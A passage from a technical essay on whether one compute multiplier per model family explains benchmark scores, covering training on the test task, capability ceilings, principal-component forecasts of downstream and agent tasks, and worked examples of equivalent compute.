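The C4 model is the best of the three on HellaSwag and PIQA and the worst on ARC-Easy and MMLU. As with Llama-13B and Yi-6B, no efficiency terms could produce this pattern. The reversal between C4 and FineWeb-Edu on HellaSwag and MMLU also occurs with Mamba and with slightly smaller models of both types. But the HellaSwag difference is small, and the MMLU losses are erratic. On FineWeb-Edu, for example, the loss fell from 3.52 to 2.24 between 365 and 417 million parameters. These models used only about $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP each, a four-thousandth of Llama-2 7B's compute, so the experiment shows that data can change the profile, but not how much it does so in large models.

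### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

A base model and its tuned versions share the same pretraining, so comparing them isolates the effect of post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compares them on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. Post-training raised scores most on IFEval and the hardest MATH problems, and much less on MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA and MuSR.

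The comparison overstates the gains from post-training because it compares each base model with the best of its tuned versions, and the study included more than 600 tuned versions of Llama-3 8B alone. But this bias affects all six tests, so it probably doesn't explain why scores on two of them rose so much more. A family with heavy post-training will therefore have a high intercept for instruction following and mathematics and a fairly ordinary one for knowledge.

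The estimate usually excludes post-training compute as well. This hardly mattered when post-training was brief chat tuning, but in reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model generates many long attempts at each problem, which can use a substantial part of the total compute.

### Training on the test task

Around the end of 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that bring pretraining closer to the tests. The Qwen team added instruction data to the pretraining mix, Stability AI reworded some of its training data to look more like question answering, and Meta chose the data mixture for Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls these practices "training on the test task" and doesn't regard them as cheating. Unlike contamination, they don't require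 the model to see any test questions.

To measure its effect, they divided 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023, and fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the guessing rate, $c_e$ is the log compute at which scores start to rise above guessing, and $N$ is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is thus the newer models' advantage at equal compute, an intercept for a whole generation. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

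Then they tuned every model in the same way and tested it again. For MMLU, the tuning was three passes through about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was three passes through about 600,000 mathematical problems. The multiple-choice tuning used 90 million tokens, roughly 1/20,000 of the number used to pretrain Llama-2 7B. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, and both gaps fell to about zero.

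The MMLU result is more precise than the GSM8K result. In a related regression, the remaining gap was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K data are therefore compatible with a remaining advantage of 6 points, about a third of the original.

The tuning may have suited older models better. Several newer models, including Llama-3 8B, got worse at the usual learning rate, so the researchers lowered it for them. To check for this bias, they let each newer model use the best of five learning rates on MMLU while the older models kept their original settings. The gap between the two groups moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

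Differences between families shrank in the same way. Before the tuning, Qwen1.5 clearly outperformed Llama-2 and Pythia at the same compute, and Pythia scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three followed very similar trends. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that families may have become more efficient, in Ruan and colleagues' sense, mainly through training on the test task.

#### Knowledge or practice with the format

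Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have come from practice with the format. In MMLU, the model sees four answers and chooses a letter. In the standard versions of HellaSwag and ARC, it never sees the options together, and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage on these two tests until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote them as lettered questions, which produced a large one. Removing the letters from MMLU eliminated the newer models' advantage there.

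This may explain much of why the four models compared at the start, which used similar compute, differ far more on MMLU than on HellaSwag. Yi-6B and Llama-13B rank in opposite order on the two tests. If that is simply because Yi-6B had more practice with lettered questions, their scores still contradict the one-axis claim, but the reversal has little to do with knowledge or common sense.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematical problems teaches a model mathematics as well as the format of the test. The older models caught up after this tuning, which shows how little training they needed to acquire the skill, but the newer models may still have been better at mathematics beforehand.

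Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried the tuned models on five harder benchmarks, without adapting the tuning data to them:

| Benchmark | Reduction in the newer models' advantage | Remaining advantage | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MuSR | Nearly all | 0.2 points or less | No |
| BBH | 40% | 1.5 points | No |
| MATH, hardest problems | 33% | More than 1 point | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 2.4 points | Yes |

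MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the tuning questions had four. After the researchers cut the test questions to four options, the remaining advantage was 1.6 points and no longer significant. Better-matched tuning might have reduced it further, but these results are still consistent with real progress in efficiency, particularly in mathematics.

An intercept fitted to untuned scores therefore poorly predicts how well a family will do on an unfamiliar kind of test. Tuning every model first makes the intercept easier to interpret and strengthens the relation with compute. Among the older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variance in MMLU scores before tuning and 95% after tuning on 64,000 examples. This is good evidence for a common compute axis on one test at a time, but it doesn't show that one multiplier works for all tests, because the models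 were tuned separately for multiple-choice questions and for mathematics.

### Compute as a ceiling

If post-training and test preparation can move scores this much, pretraining compute might determine only how good a model could become. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates that limit. Instead of a curve through the middle of the scores, it fits their 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute exceed:

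$$q(C) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta \log C), \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up to the top edge of the data. Fitting the curve to the highest score instead would give outliers too much influence. For example, one model built on Llama-3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

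For $10^{24}$ FLOP of pretraining, the estimated ceilings are 83% on IFEval, 70% on BBH, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

A ceiling on efficiency is compatible with a weaker form of the one-axis claim. If no family's efficiency term exceeds some $A_{\max}$, no score can exceed $F(A_{\max} \times C)$, and a family's intercept shows how close its developer has come to $A_{\max}$. The formula can then be used without estimating $A$ separately for each new model, but it predicts only an upper limit on the score.

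The study tested its ceilings by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models under the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is loose, since it allows 4% of models to exceed the ceiling, twice the intended share. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat ceiling that ignores compute, so accounting for compute improved the forecasts, though ignoring it did not make them terrible.

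The attainable score in mathematics kept rising. In a separate fit by model size and date, a 13-billion-parameter model's attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rises from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, in early 2026. On MMLU-Pro it rises from 15% to 52%. Some of this gain comes from pretraining newer small models on far more tokens. But a 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 13 trillion tokens uses $10^{24}$ FLOP, so the figure of 54% for that budget is what developers had achieved with the methods in the sample and is unlikely to be a lasting limit.

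*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* also fitted ceilings to principal components. The first three explained about 95% of the variance. The ceiling of the first clearly rose with compute, while those of the other two were almost flat. The paper suggests that compute drives progress mainly along one axis, in which case the rest of a model's profile would depend on its training recipe.

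This evidence is weaker than it looks. The later components are contrasts between tests, and a "best attainable" contrast has no obvious meaning. In the standard curve, $\beta$ can't be negative, so a component that declined with compute would appear flat. And a flat ceiling across all families doesn't rule out the slopes that Ruan and colleagues found within individual families.

### Why published scores cannot separate the causes

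Developers usually differ in several ways at once. A newer family usually has better-filtered data, more tokens per parameter, more post-training and more preparation for tests, and its developer may publish little about any of these. Each factor has 21 intercepts to explain, one per family, and the possible explanations are strongly correlated.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also divided the same 56 models by language instead of date. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English. After the shared tuning, the difference was small and no longer significant, so the original gap doesn't show that Chinese text makes a model better at English exams.

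Developers choose recipes and model sizes together, which can bias estimates of the effect of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute tends to come with data improvements worth another doubling of compute, a pooled fit will attribute both gains to compute and overestimate its slope by 30%, since $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.3$. Family intercepts prevent this only if the recipe stays the same within a family. For example, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list 2.4 trillion training tokens for the Qwen1.5 models up to 4 billion parameters and 4 trillion for the 7B and 14B models. In Qwen2, the smallest model has more tokens, at 12 trillion, than the 1.5B and 7B models, at 7 trillion.

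More leaderboard data would make the estimates of the intercepts more precise but would not show what causes them. The shared tuning was informative because the researchers set one ingredient to the same level in every model. They still had to assume that tuning after pretraining has about the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining, and that they tuned long enough for any head start to stop mattering.

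### An experiment that could separate them

A developer could start from a baseline recipe and choose four changes: a different data mixture, a different architecture, distillation from a fixed teacher, and instruction data in pretraining. Every combination of these changes, including none, gives 16 recipes. Training each at $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP would take $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Llama-2 7B. Using three different splits between parameters and tokens at each compute level would triple the total to $5.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, still less than Llama-2 70B. These totals exclude the teacher's compute, which would need to be recorded separately.

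For each change and each test $j$, the researchers would then find the multiplier $A_j$ at which the changed recipe with compute $C$ matches the baseline with compute $A_j C$. Under the one-axis claim, $A_j$ should be the same for every test. If the multiplier is constant, it should also be the same at all three budgets. The combinations would show whether the multipliers multiply, so that two changes with a multiplier of 2 each have a multiplier of 4 together.

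Untuned models of this size score close to chance on tests such as MMLU, so accuracy alone would be a poor way to compare them. The researchers could compare losses on the correct answers, or tune every model in the same way first. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores began to rise at $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP after tuning on 64,000 examples, compared with about $10^{22}$ FLOP without it. Testing the models before and after tuning would separate the effect of practice with the format from the other effects.

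The main limit is scale. A multiplier that stays constant from $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP could still change in much larger runs, and only a developer with a frontier-sized budget could check.

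## Predicting new tasks and stronger models from the factors

Predicting a model's score doesn't require knowing what makes its family efficient. The model's levels on the capability factors, estimated from its scores on a few common benchmarks, already include the effects of its data, its post-training and everything else its developer did. The last step of Ruan and colleagues' method uses those levels to predict performance on a downstream task, one not in the score table.

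### From benchmark scores to a forecast

The link is an S-curve applied to a weighted sum of the factors. For a model $m$ with error $E_m$ on the downstream task,

$$E_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha).$$

$S_m$ lists the model's three principal components, $\beta$ weights each component by how much the task depends on it, and $\alpha$ reflects how hard the task is. The constant $h$ is the error rate of a model with no ability at the task, so $1-h$ is the score from guessing. Ruan and colleagues restricted $h$ to between 0.8 and 1, and the best value was 1 in most experiments. All model families share the same $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $h$, as well as the same loadings.

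The procedure for testing a forecast has four steps:

1. Divide the models into a weaker group for fitting and a stronger group for testing.
2. Fill the gaps in the weaker group's benchmark scores, run PCA on them and keep three components.
3. Find the $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $h$ with the smallest squared error on the downstream task across the weaker group.
4. Calculate the stronger models' components from their own benchmark scores, using the loadings from step 2. Put these into the formula and compare the predictions with the real results.

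Each component is itself a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the whole forecast reduces to one weighted sum inside an S-curve. For example, Ruan and colleagues predicted GSM8K scores under chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked solutions and the model writes out its reasoning. They removed GSM8K from the score table first. To get the log-odds of a correct answer, their formula multiplies each benchmark score (between 0 and 1) by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts 4.77. The weights, from largest to smallest, are:

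| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 5.03 |
| HumanEval | 2.58 |
| ARC-C | 2.04 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.75 |
| Winogrande | 0.96 |
| HellaSwag | −0.10 |
| XWinograd | −2.39 |

For Llama-2 70B the log-odds come to 0.42, or 60% correct. For Llama-2 7B they come to −1.64, or 16%.

These weights are a poor guide to what the task requires. The negative weight on XWinograd may partly reflect the Phi models, which benefit from chain-of-thought prompting earlier than other families but do badly on XWinograd. It can't mean that knowing several languages makes a model worse at arithmetic. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the weight on XWinograd is +34.27, so one more percentage point on this multilingual test raises the log-odds by 0.34. Because the benchmarks are strongly correlated, very different sets of weights can fit the same models about equally well. Their predictions would differ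 mainly for models with an unusual mix of benchmark scores.

### What an accurate prediction can show

Step 4 uses the stronger models' own scores in the formula. The method therefore predicts a model's result on one test from its results on other tests, so the model must already have been trained. In July 2024, Ruan and colleagues added a clarification that their predictions are based on benchmark scores, not on training compute.

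Forecasting the score of a model that doesn't exist yet also requires a fitted line relating compute to the components, and any error in that line affects the predicted score. For GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, the log-odds rise by 2.04 for each tenfold increase in compute within the Llama-2 family. If a new family scaled at that rate but a forecaster misjudged its efficiency by a factor of two, the predicted log-odds would be off by 0.61, or about 15 percentage points near the middle of the curve.

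Accurate predictions show that scores on different tasks are correlated, but they don't show that compute raises them. Suppose all developers used the same amount of compute and differed only in the quality of their data. Models trained on better data would score higher on nearly every test, so the factors would predict scores on new tasks well, even though compute would explain none of the differences between models.

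Ruan and colleagues' compute baseline puts log compute into the S-curve in place of the components, with no term for the family. Its errors can count against raw compute as a common scale, but supporters of the one-axis claim would also expect it to do badly, because they allow each family its own efficiency. A fairer baseline would give each family an intercept. In Sloth's tests, adding one greatly reduced the error of a compute-only formula for Yi-1.5. The components also have an advantage over compute because they summarise seven or eight measurements of the finished model.

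### Extrapolating to stronger models

Ruan and colleagues usually fitted their formulas to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then tested the formulas on the other 30.

#### Tasks with sudden jumps

Some abilities seem to be absent in small models and appear suddenly at a certain scale, which researchers call emergence. The team chose four BIG-Bench tasks that earlier work had described as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Many of the 47 models were already almost perfect at arithmetic, so for those two tasks the team lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the table.

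The three components predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than compute did on all four tasks, and parameter count was even less accurate. The fitted curves are smooth, but they differ greatly in steepness. According to the published formulas, a family that scales like Llama-2 would need about six times the compute to go from 10% to 90% correct on three-digit subtraction, and nearly 160 times to do the same on unscrambling words. In a family with only a few models, the gradual improvement in subtraction could easily look like a jump.

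The advantage of the components doesn't depend much on the choice of cutoff. Ruan and colleagues moved the boundary between the weaker and stronger groups, sometimes defining it by accuracy instead of compute, and added up the errors over all the boundaries. Three components had a much lower total error than compute or parameter count in seven of eight comparisons on the emergent tasks. On an additional task, converting text into phonetic symbols, the prediction captured the general rise but not its shape. The team suggests that the benchmarks in the table don't cover that ability well.

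They also tried predicting from compute within one family, which avoids most of the differences in efficiency. They used Qwen1.5 for the two language tasks and OPT for the two arithmetic tasks. In each pair, extrapolating from compute was accurate on one task and failed on the other. Accurate extrapolation usually needed at least five models. Most families are therefore too small for this method, even though a common compute axis is most plausible within a family.

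#### Agents

An agent completes a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or browsing a website. Ruan and colleagues predicted the scores of instruction-tuned models on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top tenth of models on each, which included GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench. The models used for fitting scored at least 10 points lower than the held-out ones, yet the predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were accurate. HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas, which matches the nature of the tasks better than the weights for arithmetic do.

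This test was small, since the team lists only 27 instruction-tuned models and the top tenth is at most three. When they held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead, the formula somewhat underestimated the stronger ones. They took most of the benchmark scores for GPT-4 and Claude 2 from the developers' own reports, which may have used a different test procedure from the one for the open models. The developers have not published the compute for either model, so the test has no compute baseline and is evidence only about how scores relate to each other.

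#### Gains from chain-of-thought prompting

To predict how much a prompting technique helps, the team fitted one curve to scores without it and another to scores with it. On GSM8K they compared direct answers, chain-of-thought prompting, and chain-of-thought with self-consistency, which takes five attempts at each problem and combines their answers. Their formulas give these predictions:

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | With self-consistency |
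|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (used in the fit) | 6% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama-2 70B (held out) | 17% | 60% | 66% |

The predicted gain from chain-of-thought prompting rises from 10 points to 43, and self-consistency adds only 1 to 6 more. Ruan and colleagues report that the predictions for the stronger models were accurate under all three methods and that predictions from compute or model size were less reliable.

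Twelve models gave about the same accuracy as all 47 when the team selected families whose components were spread out in a way that determined the weights well. Predictions from randomly chosen models were much less accurate, even with 16 or 20 models. Adding a few different models to a score table therefore helps more than adding many similar ones.

#### Forecasts registered in advance

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas with the first version of the paper in May 2024 and promised to check them on future models. By September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama-3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B. These models provide a stronger test than the original split because the team could no longer adjust the method after seeing the results, though they cover only about four months of releases.

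The predictions for the four emergent tasks were accurate, including for Llama-3.1 405B, and those for chain-of-thought prompting were reasonable. The predictions for direct answers on GSM8K were somewhat off, although they followed the general trend and were still more accurate than predictions from compute. They were off possibly because the weaker models could barely do this task. The formula gives Llama-2 7B a score of only 6%, so the fit extrapolated most of the curve from its bottom end. Newer models may also have been trained more on mathematical problems than their other scores would indicate, but that should have affected the chain-of-thought predictions as well.

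The team also fitted new formulas for three harder benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. The predictions were again reasonable and better than those from compute. The team left out IFEval and MuSR because existing open models did too badly on them, and MMLU-Pro because they considered it too easy to predict from the table.

### One component or three

Ruan and colleagues got their most reliable predictions with three components, whereas one number per model would be enough to predict every task if the one-axis claim held exactly. They also report that using more than two components gave better predictions than using compute.

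This is some evidence against a single axis, but PCA can need a second component just because some tests level off earlier than others. The weights on the components are more informative. For word unscrambling and Persian questions, the team used the same models and the same score table, so the components are the same:

| Task | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6.74 | −3.22 | −1.37 |
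| Questions in Persian | 2.86 | 3.18 | −0.19 |

A higher second component lowers the predicted score on unscrambling words and raises it on Persian questions. For example, if a developer changes its recipe so that a model gains 10 points on GSM8K and loses 10 on HellaSwag, the predicted log-odds fall by 0.45 on the first task and rise by 0.18 on the second. A change in effective compute alone could not move the two predictions in opposite directions. The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper gives no standard errors for the weights and the tests are highly correlated.

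Raw compute did best at predicting an average over many tasks, the BIG-Bench Hard aggregate, where its predictions were reasonable both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging removes much of the noise in individual tasks. Averaging would also cancel some of the real differences between models' profiles, so a single axis can fit an average well even if it fits the separate scores badly.

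The Phi models were the exception. They did much better than their compute suggested, and only the components captured this. An efficiency term for the Phi family would fix the prediction for BIG-Bench Hard, but it couldn't fix the predictions for all the benchmarks. Phi-2 used almost the same training compute as Pythia-12B, but it scores much higher on MMLU (58% vs. 26%) and lower on XWinograd (53% vs. 68%). Counting the compute that went into generating Phi's synthetic data would not help either, because more compute should improve both scores.

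### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Compute predicts a model's average loss well but its test scores only weakly, partly because model families differ. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found another reason, which applies within a single family.

They studied multiple-choice tests, where a model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability. Scoring a question takes several steps. The researcher starts with the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written, converts it to a probability, and divides by the total probability of the listed options:

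$$p_{\text{options}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p(\text{option } i)}.$$

Finally, the question counts as right or wrong depending on which option has the largest share.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how strongly the result of each step correlated with compute for each question, across models and training checkpoints from the same family. They used five families and 12 benchmarks. About 90% of the ARC Challenge science questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used the log probability of the correct answer. Only 40% did after they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the listed options, and even fewer did after they scored each answer as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar decline.

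Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% on a four-option question. The model is right if the other 60% is spread evenly over the wrong options, at 20% each, but wrong if one of them has the whole 60%. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how the probability of every option changes with scale.

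The log probabilities of the correct answer and the best wrong answer both usually rise with compute, because larger models assign more probability to plausible answers. The score depends on the gap between the two. If the log probability of the correct answer rises by 0.50 per tenfold increase in compute and that of the best wrong answer by 0.45, the gap grows by only 0.05, so a 10% error in either slope would be about as large as the trend. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over questions doesn't fully solve this problem, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the answer on one question without an opposite change on another.

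This may also help explain why the components do so well. Ruan and colleagues built them mostly from accuracies, and several of their benchmarks are multiple-choice. A model that handles wrong options well will tend to benefit on many such tests, and that benefit will show up in its components but not in its compute. Some of the components' advantage over compute could therefore come from shared scoring methods rather than shared abilities. Scoring is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because GSM8K and HumanEval require the model to write its own answers.

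Schaeffer and colleagues' finding also weakens one argument against the one-axis claim, because test scores could be a noisy function of compute even if the underlying probabilities rose smoothly with it. But this noise would not produce stable differences between families, such as the one between Phi-2 and Pythia-12B.

The S-curve is another source of error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale, while others level off or even get worse, and argues that no simple family of curves covers all these cases. The paper's neural network predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic scaling laws. Part of the improvement may come from the fact that the network uses the model's earlier results on the same task.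 As with the components, past scores are a better basis for prediction than a measure of scale alone.

### Forecasts for frontier agents

Developers and governments planning ahead need forecasts for models that nobody has trained yet, so there are no benchmark scores to put into the formula. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared ways to predict a benchmark score from either training compute or release date. Some methods predict the score directly. Others first predict a single measure of general capability, either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating from votes on Chatbot Arena, and then use it to predict the score.

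The study used 38 models and six benchmarks from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. It sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and tested it on the next. The first comparison assumed that the capability measure was already known, and the component was always calculated without the target benchmark. The root mean square error was 6.8 points for the first component, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date. So one component was clearly better than compute on these tasks, though the study did not test whether more components would have been better still.

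For the complete forecast, they counted only errors on frontier models, the best at a given date or level of compute. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Starting from | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step versions, even though the compute figures were already corrected for models trained on unusually large amounts of data. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date captures both growth in compute and improvements in methods. If so, it tracks effective compute better than pretraining compute does, as expected under the one-axis claim when efficiency improves over time. But there are few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the differences are not very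 reliable.

They then predicted scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026, using release date to predict Elo and Elo to predict the score. SWE-bench Verified tests models on real software problems, Cybench on cybersecurity, and RE-Bench on machine learning research engineering. A scaffold is the program that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. The low forecasts assume a simple scaffold, while the high forecasts also use the best published results, which often come from scaffolds designed for the benchmark.

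| Benchmark | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | – |

The gap between the two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified shows that measures of the model alone can't fully predict its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one, although its training compute and capability factors were the same in both cases.

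The best score on SWE-bench Verified for 2025 was 81%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 6 points below Pimpale and colleagues' high forecast. They had expected their forecasts to be too low, if anything, because they had not allowed for reasoning models that use more computation when answering. The median human forecaster in the survey Epoch AI reviewed had predicted 88%, so the statistical method did about as well.

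The evidence on the other two benchmarks is less direct because it doesn't check Pimpale and colleagues' figures. Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than the combined forecast in a survey of more than 400 people, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. On RE-Bench, two of the group's staff expected faster progress than occurred. Together, these results suggest that the relative pace of progress on different agent tasks differed from what people expected. A forecast based on a single capability number can account for this only if the curve relating that number to each task's score stays the same as developers change what they train for.

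## When one compute multiplier per family is enough

According to the one-axis claim, a family's compute multiplier alone accounts for how its models differ from other families' models with the same training compute. Ruan and colleagues' equation for the capability factors, $S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$, gives each family six numbers. One number is enough only if the families' lines are arranged in a particular way.

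### Four ways in which families can differ

If each capability factor is one axis of a space, each model is a point in that space. As a family's compute grows, its models move along a straight line in the direction $\theta_f$. The length of $\theta_f$ is the distance they move per unit of log compute, and $\nu_f$ determines the line's position.

To find family $f$'s multiplier on factor $k$, look for the compute $C'$ at which a reference family $r$ would reach the same level:

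$$\theta_{rk}\log C' + \nu_{rk} = \theta_{fk}\log C + \nu_{fk}.$$

The multiplier is $A_k = C'/C$, so

$$\log A_k(C) = \frac{(\theta_{fk}-\theta_{rk})\log C + \nu_{fk}-\nu_{rk}}{\theta_{rk}}.$$

A single constant multiplier requires the right-hand side to be the same for every factor and at every level of compute. There are four cases:

- If both families move along the same line at the same rate, their intercepts differ by a multiple of the shared direction, $\nu_f - \nu_r = a\,\theta_r$. Then $\log A_k = a$ for every factor and at every scale.
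- If they move along the same line at different rates, with $\theta_f = c\,\theta_r$, then $\log A_k = (c-1)\log C + a$. All factors share one multiplier, but it changes with scale.
- If they move along parallel lines at the same rate, then $\log A_k = (\nu_{fk}-\nu_{rk})/\theta_{rk}$. Each factor has its own constant multiplier.
- If their lines have different directions, the multiplier varies by factor and by scale.

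In an invented example, a reference family scores 20 in mathematics and 40 in language at $10^{22}$ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points in mathematics and 10 in language. The table compares this family with four others. Each pair of scores lists mathematics first, and each pair of multipliers lists the value at $10^{22}$ FLOP before the value at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

| Family | Scores at 10²² | Scores at 10²⁴ | Mathematics multipliers | Language multipliers |
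|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20, 40 | 60, 60 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Same line, same rate | 40, 50 | 80, 70 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Same line, faster | 20, 40 | 80, 70 | 1, 10 | 1, 10 |
| Parallel line | 40, 40 | 80, 60 | 10, 10 | 1, 1 |
| Different direction | 20, 40 | 80, 50 | 1, 10 | 1, 0.1 |

The one-axis claim holds for the two families on the reference line. For each of their models, the reference family would have the same scores in both skills at some level of compute, which is the model's effective compute. But effective compute is $A \times C$ with a constant $A$ only for the family with the same rate as the reference family, and the faster family needs a second number for its rate. The two families have identical scores at $10^{24}$ FLOP, so comparing them only at that level of compute wouldn't show that their rates differ.

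One compute multiplier is not enough for the other two families. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, the parallel family matches in mathematics a reference model with ten times its compute, and in language a reference model with equal compute, so no single reference model matches it in both.

With three factors and 21 families, as in the 77-model table, using one constant multiplier per family requires 26 numbers, six for the reference family and one for each of the other 20. Allowing families to move along the same line at different rates raises the total to 46, while allowing parallel lines at a common rate instead raises it to 66. Ruan and colleagues' full equation, which allows different directions, has 126.

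Scores alone determine where the models lie, so checking whether families share a line doesn't require compute figures and could include GPT-4. Compute is needed only to measure how fast each family moves along the line. The one-axis claim would also hold if all families followed the same curve through the space of scores instead of a straight line.

The formula of Maia Polo and colleagues has shared slopes and a separate efficiency for each skill, so it gives parallel lines for families trained on the same number of tokens. The lines coincide only if the difference in efficiency between families happens to equal the same compute multiplier for every skill.

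The lines may not coincide even if families good at producing one skill are equally good at producing the others. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* measures efficiency in standard deviations across families. It estimates that, for models trained on 1 trillion tokens, an advantage of one standard deviation in mathematics has the same effect as a tenfold increase in parameters, and so in compute. In common sense, the same advantage matches only a 3.3-fold increase, because common sense responds more strongly to size. A family one standard deviation above average in both would therefore have a compute multiplier of 10 for mathematics and 3.3 for common sense.

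### Equivalent compute depends on the task

Ruan and colleagues plot each model's equivalent compute, the training compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match it. This unit can look like a single axis of capability. They introduced it because most readers find FLOP easier to interpret than an arbitrary capability score, and they chose Llama-2 because it was a widely used and representative open family.

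The calculation starts from the formula for predicting a downstream task, in which $\beta$ weights the capability factors and $\alpha$ reflects the task's difficulty. It gives each model a score of $P_m = \beta^\top S_m + \alpha$. Within the reference family, $P$ is a straight line in log compute with slope $w_r = \beta^\top\theta_r$ and intercept $b_r = \beta^\top\nu_r + \alpha$. In practice, the team fits this line directly to the Llama-2 models. Solving it for compute gives the equivalent compute $\bar C_{m,r}$ of any model $m$:

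$$\log \bar C_{m,r} = \frac{\beta^\top S_m + \alpha - b_r}{w_r}.$$

Substituting the expressions for $b_r$ and $w_r$ turns this into

$$\log \bar C_{m,r} = \frac{\beta^\top (S_m - \nu_r)}{\beta^\top \theta_r}.$$

The task's difficulty $\alpha$ cancels, but its weights $\beta$ remain. They cancel for every task only if $S_m - \nu_r$ is a multiple of $\theta_r$, that is, if the model lies on the reference family's line. Any other model's equivalent compute depends on the task. Two plots can therefore show the same model at different horizontal positions even if both axes are in Llama-2 FLOP.

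In the invented example, the parallel family's model at $10^{22}$ FLOP has an equivalent compute of $10^{23}$ for a task that depends only on mathematics and $10^{22}$ for one that depends only on language. If a task weights the two skills equally, the equivalent compute is about $4.6 \times 10^{22}$. But if language has a negative weight as large as the positive weight on mathematics, the equivalent compute is $10^{24}$, ten times the higher of the two single-skill values. Negative weights are common in the published formulas, so this can happen with real tasks.

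Microsoft's Phi-2, for example, was trained with $2.27 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The formula for GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting gives log-odds of 0.81 from Phi-2's benchmark scores, compared with 0.42 for Llama-2 70B. On the Llama-2 line, log-odds of 0.81 correspond to about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so Phi-2's compute multiplier relative to Llama-2 is nearly 60.

Part of this multiplier comes from Phi-2's low score on the multilingual test XWinograd, 23 points below Llama-2 7B's. XWinograd has a negative weight in the GSM8K formula, so the low score nearly doubles Phi-2's equivalent compute. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd has a large positive weight, so the same gap alone would divide Phi-2's equivalent compute by more than 20.

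### Real families measured against Llama-2

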